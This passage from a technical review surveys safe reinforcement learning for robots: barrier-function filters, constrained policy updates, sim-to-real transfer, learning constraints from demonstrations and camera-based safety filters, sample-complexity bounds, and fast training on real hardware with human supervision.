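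Their method combines a filter with a safety reward. Suppose a robot is $h = 0.5$ m from an obstacle and the barrier condition limits its approach speed to $2h$, or 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces the simulated robot's speed to 1 m/s, but the safety reward depends on the proposed 1.5 m/s. Two unsafe proposals that lead to the same filtered motion can therefore receive different scores, which gives the learner the information that Cao and colleagues found it lacks with an ordinary filter.

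The filter treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. This simplification gives a formula for the safe action, so the simulator doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. The formula comes from continuous time, but the simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions,

$$h(q_k)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(q_0)-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t},$$

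where $q_k$ is the position after $k$ steps and $\mu(\Delta t)$ bounds the error from treating $h$ as a straight line during a step. With $\alpha=2$ and steps of 0.01 s, the first term lets $h$ shrink by at most 2% per step. The second term vanishes as the steps get shorter.

This proof applies to the simplified robot while the filter is on. No theorem covers the full humanoid without the filter, so the evidence for that case is experimental. Yang and colleagues trained policies with randomised dynamics and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter or further training. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would cause policies trained without CBF-RL to fail. This approach loses the formal guarantee that a filter on the robot would give, but the policy runs without barrier calculations or the state estimates they need.

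### Constraining each update: a humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* constrains changes to the policy instead of the robot's actions. It defines safety as a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation in an episode to $\delta$. This limit is 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the objective to minimise (the negative of the expected reward) and $V_1(\theta)$ the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, so that $V_1\le 0$ is safe. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the algorithm chooses the direction of change $\xi$ that solves

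$$\min_\xi \tfrac12\lVert \xi+\nabla V_0(\theta)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V_1(\theta)+\nabla V_1(\theta)^\top\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0,$$

and moves the parameters by $h\,\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. The quadratic term allows for the curvature that CPO's straight-line approximation of the cost ignores. In the earlier example with a cost of $4v^2$ and a budget of 25, CPO went from 2 m/s past the limit of 2.5. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=8$ and $h=0.5$, the new rule allows at most 2.25 m/s, then 2.375, then 2.44. The speed approaches the limit without crossing it.

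In practice, the algorithm first makes an ordinary PPO update. It keeps the update if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise replaces it with an update in a direction that does satisfy it.

With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe would stay safe at every update. When gradients are estimated from samples, the main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$ over $K$ updates, the violation never exceeds a margin made up of sampling error and bias in the estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that margin. The proof requires smooth functions, bounded estimates and a solution to the optimisation problem at every update.

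It also requires far more data than the experiments used. With $d$ network parameters, gradient samples whose components are at most 1 and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the number of episodes per update must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{2d\,\log(4d/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The squatting policy's network has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\bar\delta=10^{-5}$, that implies roughly 800 million episodes per update, whereas the experiment used 4,096 segments of 24 steps each. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't meet the conditions on sample size and step size, and that it has no tight bounds on the bias.

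The experiments also enforce a weaker constraint than the joint chance constraint as defined. A yes-or-no signal for the whole episode tended to stall learning, so they limit a sum of costs instead. Without discounting, limiting this sum would guarantee the joint constraint. But the experiments use a discount of 0.99, which makes an unsafe step at the end of a 500-step episode count about 150 times less than one at the start. For $\delta=0.1$ and an episode of that length, the proven upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A stricter cost would restore the 90% guarantee but make the robot more cautious.

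The simulated results are much better than these bounds. A Unitree G1 learned to walk while keeping its body upright and at least 0.67 m high, to squat without dropping below 0.4 m, and to crawl with its body and head no higher than 0.2 m. It violated these limits much less often than with plain PPO. On the squatting task, the method was safer and performed better than CPO, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at similar performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well once the researchers had found the right weight, so the method's practical advantage there was avoiding that search.

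The aerial robot, a small drone called a Crazyflie, had to fly to changing targets while some obstacles moved at random and others moved towards it. In simulation, its violation rate stayed low throughout training, and its reward was comparable to PPO's.

The researchers then ran the policies on both robots without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and the humanoid performed its learned motions. The paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials or the number of violations in them. Its violation rates are the share of simulated training episodes with at least one violation, so they can't show whether the real robots met the 90% and 95% targets. The theorem also concerns safety during training, which took place in the simulator.

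### Where the simulator falls short

Brunke and colleagues note in their survey that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions made in formulating the problem. Even with the same policy weights, a proof about simulated dynamics applies to the robot only with a further assumption about how the simulator and the robot differ. SPiDR states such an assumption. The humanoid and drone study relies on domain randomisation and has no theorem covering the transfer.

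The assumption is least convincing for tasks that depend on contact. Liu and colleagues' air hockey arm at first lost most of its accuracy on the real table, and in tasks that involve gripping, a slightly different angle can make a firm grip slip.

Domain randomisation varies the numbers in a simulator's equations, such as mass and friction, so the equations must already be roughly right. This is difficult for soft objects. For a half-full milk carton that bends under a robot's fingers, the engineer would need a good model of both the carton and the moving liquid. People are even harder to model because they react to the robot. The drone's simulated obstacles moved towards it or at random, but a person might step aside, freeze or reach out to catch it. Thumm and colleagues' filter avoids predicting such reactions by assuming limits on how people can move, but it must then run on the robot.

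A finished policy also doesn't learn from changes after deployment. If a car's brakes wear beyond the range the policy trained on, the car will keep braking too late. Within that range, a policy with a memory could adjust without further learning, because it could infer the brakes' strength from how the car first responds to them. As and colleagues note that, in theory, the best policy under domain randomisation may need such a memory, but they train policies without one for simplicity. Beyond the range, the robot has to learn on hardware, where exploration is dangerous again. As and colleagues suggest combining simulated training with safe online exploration, as SOOPER does.

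### The record on real robots

Supporters of simulated training reply that most of reinforcement learning's successes on robots came from training in simulation. Domain randomisation is the "de facto tool" for transfer, according to As and colleagues, who cite work on walking robots and on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. The humanoid and drone study opens with three other well-known successes that relied mainly on simulated training: agile four-legged walking (2019), a robot hand that manipulates objects (2020) and drone racing at champion level (2023). These examples support the claim that simulated training works on difficult machines, although neither paper reports how many projects succeeded or failed with each approach.

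The same evidence is weaker support for safety, because a drone can win races while crashing more often than an engineer would accept near people. SPiDR's experiments on the Go1 show why performance and safety need to be measured separately. Ordinary domain randomisation lost about as much reward in the transfer as SPiDR did, and its reward alone did not show that it had broken the joint limits.

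## Where a safety function comes from when nobody can write it down

The limits in those hardware trials, such as the Go1's joint ranges and the edges of the drone's arena, were easy to write as formulas. Nobody has a formula for when a bag of sweets will spill, how hard a robot can squeeze a peach without bruising it, or how closely it can pass behind somebody without alarming them.

Most of the theory takes the safety function as given. In all seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey, the cost function or the set of unsafe states is part of the problem statement. This assumption can be defended because an engineer can often replace a rule that nobody can write down with a stricter one that is easy to write. For example, a robot won't spill a half-full cup if it keeps the cup nearly upright and accelerates gently, so the engineer doesn't need a formula for how the liquid moves.

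This substitution fails when safety depends on how the robot handles an object. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm picked up an open bag of sweets. Lifting the bag by its open end was safe, but pulling it up sharply by the closed end emptied it onto the table. A limit on the hand's height or speed would forbid both lifts or allow both. Assuming a known safety function is therefore reasonable for joint limits and mapped obstacles, but doubtful for many of the mistakes a household robot could make. For those mistakes, somebody has to supply examples instead of a formula.

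### Safe demonstrations with unknown rewards

The examples can come from people who already do the task safely. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers drivers who take different routes and have different preferences, so each maximises a different reward that the learner doesn't know. The method assumes that all the drivers stay within the same cost budgets, and that each cost is a weighted sum of features an engineer can measure, such as speed or closeness to other cars. The learner doesn't know the budgets or the weights.

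The method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by its expected feature totals $f(\pi_i)$. Expected cost is a weighted sum of these totals, so averaging the totals of two policies also averages their costs. If both policies are within budget, the average is too. A robot could achieve this average by tossing a coin before each trip to decide which policy to follow. CoCoRL therefore accepts every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

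$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi : f(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

Suppose three people steer a delivery robot through a hospital. The features are $x$, the seconds per trip that the robot moves faster than walking pace, and $y$, the seconds it spends within half a metre of a person. The three people average $(2,1)$, $(10,1)$ and $(2,5)$. The accepted region is the triangle between these points:

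$$x\ge 2,\qquad y\ge 1,\qquad x+2y\le 12 .$$

A new policy has totals $(5,2)$. These are a weighted average of the three demonstrations' totals, with weights 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so the policy can't exceed a budget that all three respected.

Suppose the hospital's unwritten rule is $x+2y\le 14$. A policy at $(6,4)$ obeys it, but CoCoRL rejects the policy because it lies outside the triangle. CoCoRL also rejects $(1,2)$, where the robot moves fast for less time than in any demonstration. The hospital might also forbid driving too slowly, because slow robots block the corridor, and the demonstrations are consistent with such a rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger region is safe to accept. For any policy outside the region CoCoRL accepts, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

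CoCoRL can fail if its features are poorly chosen. Suppose the demonstrators pass a post 1 m to its left or 1 m to its right, and sideways position is the only feature. The average of −1 and 1 is 0, so CoCoRL would accept driving straight into the post. The assumption about costs fails here because the danger of hitting the post is not proportional to sideways position. The engineer has to include closeness to the post as a feature, which requires knowing in advance that posts matter.

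For safety, the demonstrations only have to be safe, not efficient. To find the best safe policy as well, the method needs varied demonstrations that are at least nearly optimal for their own rewards. If the rewards are also weighted sums of the features, the demonstrations are exactly optimal and the true region has at most $m$ corners, then

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/m)}{\log(1-\delta/m)}$$

demonstrations are enough to include a best policy for a new task with probability at least $1-\delta$. With four corners and $\delta=0.05$, that is 349 demonstrations. Each of these is a whole policy, whose average totals the engineer has to estimate from recorded trips. For the hospital robot, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 410 trips from each of the three people to keep any excess cost below 1 on a scale that runs to 100.

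Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in small grid worlds and in a driving simulator, but not on a robot. The demonstrations came from optimised controllers instead of people. About 200 demonstrations were enough for the simulated car to cross an intersection safely and earn a high reward. The car could also learn the constraints from left and right turns alone and then drive straight on. When the optimiser found no policy inside the accepted region, the car stood still before the intersection.

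Methods that turned the constraints into a reward penalty mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. This is partly because the best policy under a risk budget may have to choose at random, for example by taking a risky shortcut on half its trips, while a learner that only maximises reward always has an optimal policy that makes fixed choices.

### Known rewards and inverse constrained reinforcement learning

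An engineer can learn more from a demonstration if they know what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a person steers a robot around a rug although the direct route is 3 m shorter. If the person's only aim was to arrive quickly, the detour suggests that the rug is off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the task of inferring, from experts' demonstrations, the constraints they implicitly follow (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

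A common algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to maximise the known reward under the current estimate of the constraint. Then it looks for the cost function that best separates this learner from the expert:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\ \big[J_c(\pi_{\text{learner}})-J_c(\pi_{\text{expert}})\big].$$

In the example, the first learner drives across the rug. Since the expert never does, the second step assigns a high cost to the rug, and the next learner goes around it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) obtains a barrier function this way. *ILCL* (2025) extends constraint learning to temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events.

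*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constraint learned from demonstrations is usually broader than the rule the expert had in mind. A safe expert avoids the obstacle and every state from which a collision is inevitable. The algorithm can't distinguish the two from demonstrations, because the expert enters neither, so under ideal conditions it learns a constraint that rules out both. This gives the robot the boundary of the safe set without a separate calculation.

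However, that boundary is specific to the demonstrator's machine. If a car that can brake at 3 m/s² supplied the demonstrations, the learned constraint keeps a car moving at 3 m/s at least 1.5 m from the wall. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only about 1.1 m, so the constraint is too strict for it. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m and would crash if a filter used the learned boundary as its safe set. Its controller must treat the boundary as a new obstacle and plan ahead to avoid it.

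Qadri and colleagues checked their theory on simulated vehicles that drove around a circular obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for each of two vehicle models. The learned constraint resembled the set of irrecoverable states, which covered a larger area for the less agile vehicle. Most errors were in places the demonstrations covered poorly. Adding demonstrations would have required a lot more training, because each came from a different task and the algorithm has to train a policy for every task.

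An engineer who doesn't know the reward can't rely on inferring it before inferring the constraints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that safety constraints can make the reward harder to identify from behaviour. If a demonstrator walks around a rug to look out of a window, an algorithm that assumes they wanted the shortest route will wrongly infer that the rug is forbidden.

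### What demonstrations cannot reveal

A boundary can't be learned from demonstrations that never come near it. If all three people in the hospital stayed close to $(2,1)$, CoCoRL would accept only a tiny region, and the robot would be safe but might not be able to do its job. More recordings of the same people would not help, because the region grows only when somebody behaves differently and still stays within the rules.

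When the reward is known, the learned constraint can also miss a hazard. Suppose a glass cabinet stands in a corner that no demonstrated task gave anyone a reason to visit. Neither the expert nor the learner goes there, so comparing them provides no information about the cabinet. If a later task leads past it, the learned constraint may not protect it. The proof by Qadri and colleagues avoids this by assuming that the learner visits every state and the expert visits every safe state, which is hard to achieve in practice.

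People may also avoid a state for reasons unrelated to safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent demonstrators limited by the control interface, a blocked view or imprecise control. Its method lets the robot look for better behaviour than it was shown. On a physical WidowX arm, the method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for imitation. A method that treated every state the demonstrators avoided as dangerous would have ruled out these faster movements.

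CoCoRL also depends on every demonstration being safe. If one person in the hospital breaks the rule with totals of $(16,1)$, the triangle expands to include $(14,1)$, which also breaks the rule. The method would then certify an unsafe policy, and nobody could detect the mistake from the other demonstrations.

### Interventions and force sensors

A person can also let the robot work and stop it when something looks wrong. Nakamura and colleagues mention earlier work that learned failure states from such interventions. Stopping a robot is easier than steering it through a demonstration. This method also suits rules about alarming people, since pressing the stop button is direct evidence of alarm. But the engineer has to assume that the supervisor stops the robot whenever there is danger and only then. A supervisor who steps in early makes the safe set too small, and one who is distracted leaves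 a dangerous state labeled "safe".

A force sensor provides labels without a supervisor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to push a wooden cube to a target, subtracting reward whenever the measured force or torque reached a threshold of 50 N. They then transferred the policy to a physical UR5e arm and ran each of four strategies ten times, counting any collision as a failure. Force sensing raised the success rate in simulation and on the robot, but the robot succeeded far less often.

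An engineer using this method must assume that danger produces force and that the threshold is right. 50 N may be harmless to a wooden block but far too much for a peach. Tipping an open carton takes little force, so the threshold may miss the spill.

### Labels from images and language

A camera can show a spill that a force sensor misses. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories on a Franka arm and labelled failures in the images by hand. They used the recordings to train a world model, a network that turns each image into a numerical code $z$ and predicts how the code changes after an action. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learned to return a negative number for a spill. Reachability analysis then uses this classifier in place of the engineer's margin:

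$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted code after action $a$. A filter takes over when $V$ comes close to zero. The person labels only visible spills, and the calculation finds the earlier states from which a spill is unavoidable.

A policy that was bad at grasping the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The same filter worked with bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of sweets from another brand, which came in stiffer bags. The team thinks the network recognised the new bags as similar but couldn't predict how they would move.

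Later studies, at least two of them by members of the same team, used the same camera-based approach for other dangers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies it to the block-stacking game Jenga, and its filter also avoids states where the world model is uncertain. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user set the constraint at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies dangers that an ordinary camera can't detect. All three studies used physical Franka arms.

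| Study | Failure to avoid | Recorded trajectories | Source of the safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Spilling sweets | 1,300, including 150 demonstrations with spills | Labels by hand |
| *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* | Collapse of a block tower | 720, including 90 failures | Recorded failures |
| *AnySafe* | Sweeping objects into a forbidden area | 1,300 | Positions of the objects in 300 labelled trajectories |
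| Kim and colleagues, wax | Overheating | 180 | Thermal camera |
| Kim and colleagues, rice | Spilling from an opaque bottle | 650 | More than five visible grains |

These methods need recordings of failures, or at least of states that count as failures, and an image that shows whether one has occurred, but no formula for the danger or hand-written model of the objects. Nakamura and colleagues expect that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could take over the labelling, but they did not test this.

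A user could tell the robot in words what to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how filters that take these instructions fail in manipulation tasks. In one block-stacking task, the filter did not enforce collision avoidance, so the arm became more likely to hit the stack as it grew. In other cases, the filter moved the arm out of the camera's view, which made it less effective. The user doesn't have to write a formula, but still has to think of every rule that matters, and the network has to connect the words to the camera images.

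### Guarantees for an estimated safety function

A proof that a robot satisfies its constraint applies to the constraint the robot was given. Let $U$ be the truly unsafe states and $\hat U$ the states that the estimate marks as unsafe. Then

$$\mathbb P[\text{enter }U]\ \le\ \mathbb P[\text{enter }\hat U]+\mathbb P[\text{enter }U\setminus\hat U].$$

The last term is the probability of reaching a dangerous state that the estimate missed. If a filter keeps the first term on the right at 1% but the robot reaches such a state in 5% of episodes, the bound on the true failure rate is 6%, and a more reliable filter can't bring that bound below 5%. Learning may increase the last term, because the learner isn't penalized for reaching these states and will go there if the reward is high.

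A low error rate on recorded states is weak evidence of safety. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues' image-based filter wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe. But when they started the car in 250 states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the learned safety policy failed from ten (4%). The failure rate can be higher than the classification error rate because a car passes through many states on each run, and the learned policy can choose the wrong action even in a correctly classified state. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

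Avoiding unfamiliar states reduces the risk from missed dangers, but only if the sensors can detect the difference. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a thermal and an ordinary camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone. A classifier that used only ordinary images was 87% accurate on recorded data, but its accuracy fell to 63%, not far above chance, when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

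Training the world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones partly solved the problem. The robot later used only the ordinary camera. The arm then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures, so it had learned to avoid overheating without being able to tell how hot the wax was.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues obtained a statistical guarantee by calibrating the filter on real failures. They let the arm spill rice 50 times and recorded the spill probability the model had predicted each time. Suppose the filter's threshold is the sixth-lowest of these predictions. If the next spill comes from the same conditions, its prediction is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps below, between and above the recorded ones. The filter misses the spill if the prediction falls below the threshold, which has a 6/51 chance, or about 12%.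 This technique, conformal prediction, works even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

With a target of 12%, the arm spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, both with the camera alone and with an added touch sensor. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tip, the filter allowed the motion in 60% of trials with the touch sensor and 18% with the camera alone. Calibration therefore made up for the camera's poorer estimate, but it also made the filter refuse many safe motions.

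This method needs more recorded failures as the target gets stricter. To limit missed failures to 1% without rejecting every action, it needs at least 99, which is practical to collect when a failure means spilled rice but not when it means an injured person. The guarantee also assumes that later trials resemble the calibration trials. Kim and colleagues kept the pouring policy fixed, but a robot that keeps learning changes its behaviour and may need a new calibration after each update.

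## How much robot time learning takes

Learning takes robot time, as does every recorded spill and every new calibration. Vignola and colleagues name sample efficiency and safety as the two basic barriers to training a policy during deployment. If sample efficiency is the bigger barrier, most learning would stay in the simulator even if every robot had a perfect safety function. Step counts from simulated studies suggest that it is, but experiments on physical robots since 2022 suggest otherwise, at least for short tasks.

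### From steps to hours

The time a robot would need for training is the number of training steps divided by the number of actions it takes per second. Ten million steps would take about 5.8 days at 20 actions per second and about 1.9 days at 60. The table gives the equivalent robot time for the Safety Gym and SafeExplorer experiments, all of which ran in simulation.

| Simulated experiment | Steps per run | At 20 Hz | At 60 Hz |
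|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, Point and Car | 10 million | 5.8 days | 1.9 days |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 100 million | 58 days | 19 days |
| SafeExplorer, HalfCheetah and Ant | 8 million | 4.6 days | 1.5 days |
| SafeExplorer, Go1 | 16 million | 9.3 days | 3.1 days |

These times assume that the robot never stops. Ten million steps make 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and a 30-second reset after each episode adds 83 hours. Researchers repeat every run because results vary with the random seed. Daneshmand and colleagues used ten seeds, so their Go1 results for a single algorithm would take about 93 days on a real robot at 20 Hz, including resets but not repairs. They acknowledge that sample complexity limits training from scratch on real robots, and they don't present SafeExplorer as practical for that purpose. An engineer could use it to fine-tune a policy already trained in simulation.

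However, the number of control steps is an imperfect measure of experience. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) lists earlier experiments in which one walking robot took 45,000 control steps in ten minutes and another took 60,000 in an hour and a half. At a higher control rate, a robot completes the same number of steps in less time, but it moves less between actions, so the learner may need more steps.

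### What a strict constraint costs in samples

Part of the robot time is due to the constraint itself, and a better algorithm can't remove it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) works out how many samples a learner needs in a CMDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions when the learner knows the reward and safety functions but not the dynamics. Both functions are at most 1 per step, so their discounted totals lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

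The learner has to find a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's expected cost may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$N_{\text{relaxed}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{strict}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

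The first bound is the same as for an unconstrained problem. In the second, $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can solve the hardest problems with substantially fewer samples.

Dividing the two expressions gives the price of strictness:

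$$\frac{N_{\text{strict}}}{N_{\text{relaxed}}} \sim \frac{1}{\big((1-\gamma)\,\zeta\big)^2}.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the budget is 25 and the most cautious policy has an expected cost of 15. Then $\zeta$ is 10 and the ratio is $1/(0.01 \times 10)^2 = 100$. Lowering the budget to 20 reduces $\zeta$ to 5 and raises the ratio to 400. At a budget of 16, the ratio is 10,000. Taken literally, a ratio of 100 would turn 20 minutes of learning into 33 hours.

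The factor arises because a learner that must not exceed the budget has to aim below it, by a margin $\Delta$ that covers its estimation error. It can lower the expected cost by $\Delta$ by following the most cautious policy on a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of the runs. If those runs earn nothing, the expected reward falls by up to $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To keep this loss within $\varepsilon$, the margin can be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the learner has to estimate costs that accurately. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 10$, it needs an accuracy of $0.1\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which takes a hundred times as many samples because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

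If the budget equals the lowest achievable cost, there is no margin and the formula gives no finite number. A rule such as "never touch a person" leaves no margin because its budget is zero. An engineer who can write the rule down would do better to enforce it with a filter than to have the robot estimate its expected cost.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies tasks without discounting, where the learner maximises the average reward per step. Its upper bound for the strict case again has an extra factor of $1/\zeta^2$.

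Even the strict version concerns only the average cost of the finished policy. The learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. On a robot, this would mean placing the car 10 cm from the wall at full speed as often as the algorithm requires. The theory does not penalize violations during learning, which also explains why knowing the safety function in advance reduces the number of samples so little. In the relaxed case, having to learn the reward and $K$ cost functions from samples raises the total number of samples only by a factor of about $\log(K+1)$. On a robot, the benefit of a known safety function is that nobody has to collect the dangerous samples.

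The absolute numbers in these bounds are of little use for robots. A seven-joint arm has $10^{14}$ states even if each joint's position and speed are limited to ten values each. The bounds also describe the hardest possible problems, whereas a robot's dynamics are usually much more regular.

### Learning on hardware without a formal guarantee

In 2022, Smith and colleagues trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, to walk in about 20 minutes. All the training took place on the real robot, starting from random actions. The robot took 20 actions a second and needed fewer than 20,000 in total, or about 17 minutes of data. After five minutes it was inching forward. After ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after fifteen it could take large steps and stay balanced. The robot learned to walk four times on foam mats in the laboratory, then on a mattress,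 bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

For comparison, Smith and colleagues cite a project that trained the same type of robot in simulation with 1.2 billion samples, or about four and a half months of experience. The extra experience also produced a more general policy, which could walk on many kinds of ground, whereas Smith and colleagues trained a separate policy for each surface.

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents software that trains robot arms that use cameras in similar times. An arm took 20 minutes to learn to plug a connector into a circuit board and 31 to learn to press a cable into a clip. Learning to move an object between two bins took 105 minutes, because the arm learned one policy to move the object and another to put it back. In tests, the policies succeeded in all 100 attempts at each task. Researchers at another university then set up the software in under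 three hours and spent 19 minutes training an arm to insert a peg. That arm also succeeded in all 100 attempts.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tackled harder tasks by adding a human operator who could take over the arm during training. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned twelve skills, including inserting memory cards, assembling parts of a shelf and knocking a block out of a tower with a whip. Eleven took 1 to 2.5 hours each to learn. The twelfth, fitting a flexible belt around pulleys with two arms, took six hours to learn. Every skill reached a 100% success rate, compared with an average of about 50% for a policy that only imitated people.

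*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the operator's corrections with automatic ones. Its system, AutoSERL, learned six tasks in 8 to 45 minutes each, and with the corrections switched off, its policies succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task. AutoSERL needed 154 minutes in total, while HIL-SERL needed 237 to reach the same success rate. AutoSERL was faster on the three hanging tasks, equally fast on two others and two minutes slower at inserting a USB plug.

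| System | Training time | Success in tests | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, walking | About 20 minutes per surface | Walked on all five surfaces | People lifted the robot back into the training area |
| Luo and colleagues, SERL | 20 to 53 minutes per policy | 100 of 100 for each task | 20 demonstrations per task |
| Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL | 1 to 6 hours per skill | 100% for each skill | 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections on most tasks, some manual resets |
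| Liu and colleagues, AutoSERL | 8 to 45 minutes per task | 50 of 50 for each task | One demonstration, and a person to mark successes |

For such tasks, robot time is no longer a convincing reason to avoid learning on hardware. But the tasks are all short, and the arms worked in a small space. In the AutoSERL experiments, the hand could move at most 4 cm to either side of its starting position, and in the main comparison the objects were always in the same place. Luo and colleagues note in the HIL-SERL paper that the number of samples needed grows with the size of the state and action spaces and with the length of the task, until training on a real robot becomes impractical. Tidying a whole kitchen may well be beyond that point.

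None of the four systems has a proven limit on failures during training. They rely on precautions that an engineer builds in by hand. The walking robot ended an episode when it tilted more than 30 degrees, and it wore a protective shell. Its learning curves record walking speed, so they don't show how often it fell. SERL limits how hard the arm can push. The learned policy sets a target position 10 times a second, and a simpler controller pulls the hand towards it like a damped spring, 1,000 times a second. If the policy chose a target below the table's surface, the spring would stretch and press the hand down hard. The controller therefore keeps the target within a distance $\Delta$ of the hand, which limits the force from the spring and damper to

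$$k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f,$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness, $k_d$ the damping and $f$ the controller's frequency. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a $\Delta$ of 1 mm, for example, the spring can't push with more than 2 N. This precaution needs no model of the circuit board, but like a force sensor it does nothing about spills.

### The people beside the robot

The training times leave out much of the human work. For HIL-SERL, an operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images provides the reward. The operator then gives the 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches the arm and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. On some tasks,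 the operator also puts the objects back before each attempt.

Too many corrections can harm training. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that carry the task through to success, because these make the critic overestimate the policy's performance and can make training unstable. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affects learning. It recommends letting the robot explore within its safety limits after it has strayed far from the task, and giving a full demonstration only after five failed episodes in a row.

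AutoSERL's corrections come from its single demonstration. The system compares the hand's position with a section of the demonstrated path, and this section advances along the path as the episode goes on. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point, the system steers it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards along the path. If the hand is near the object and makes no progress for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The person who recorded the path kept clear of obstacles, so following it also avoids collisions. Somebody still has to mark whether each attempt succeeded. Liu and colleagues note that one demonstration gives too little information to recover from widely varied failures.

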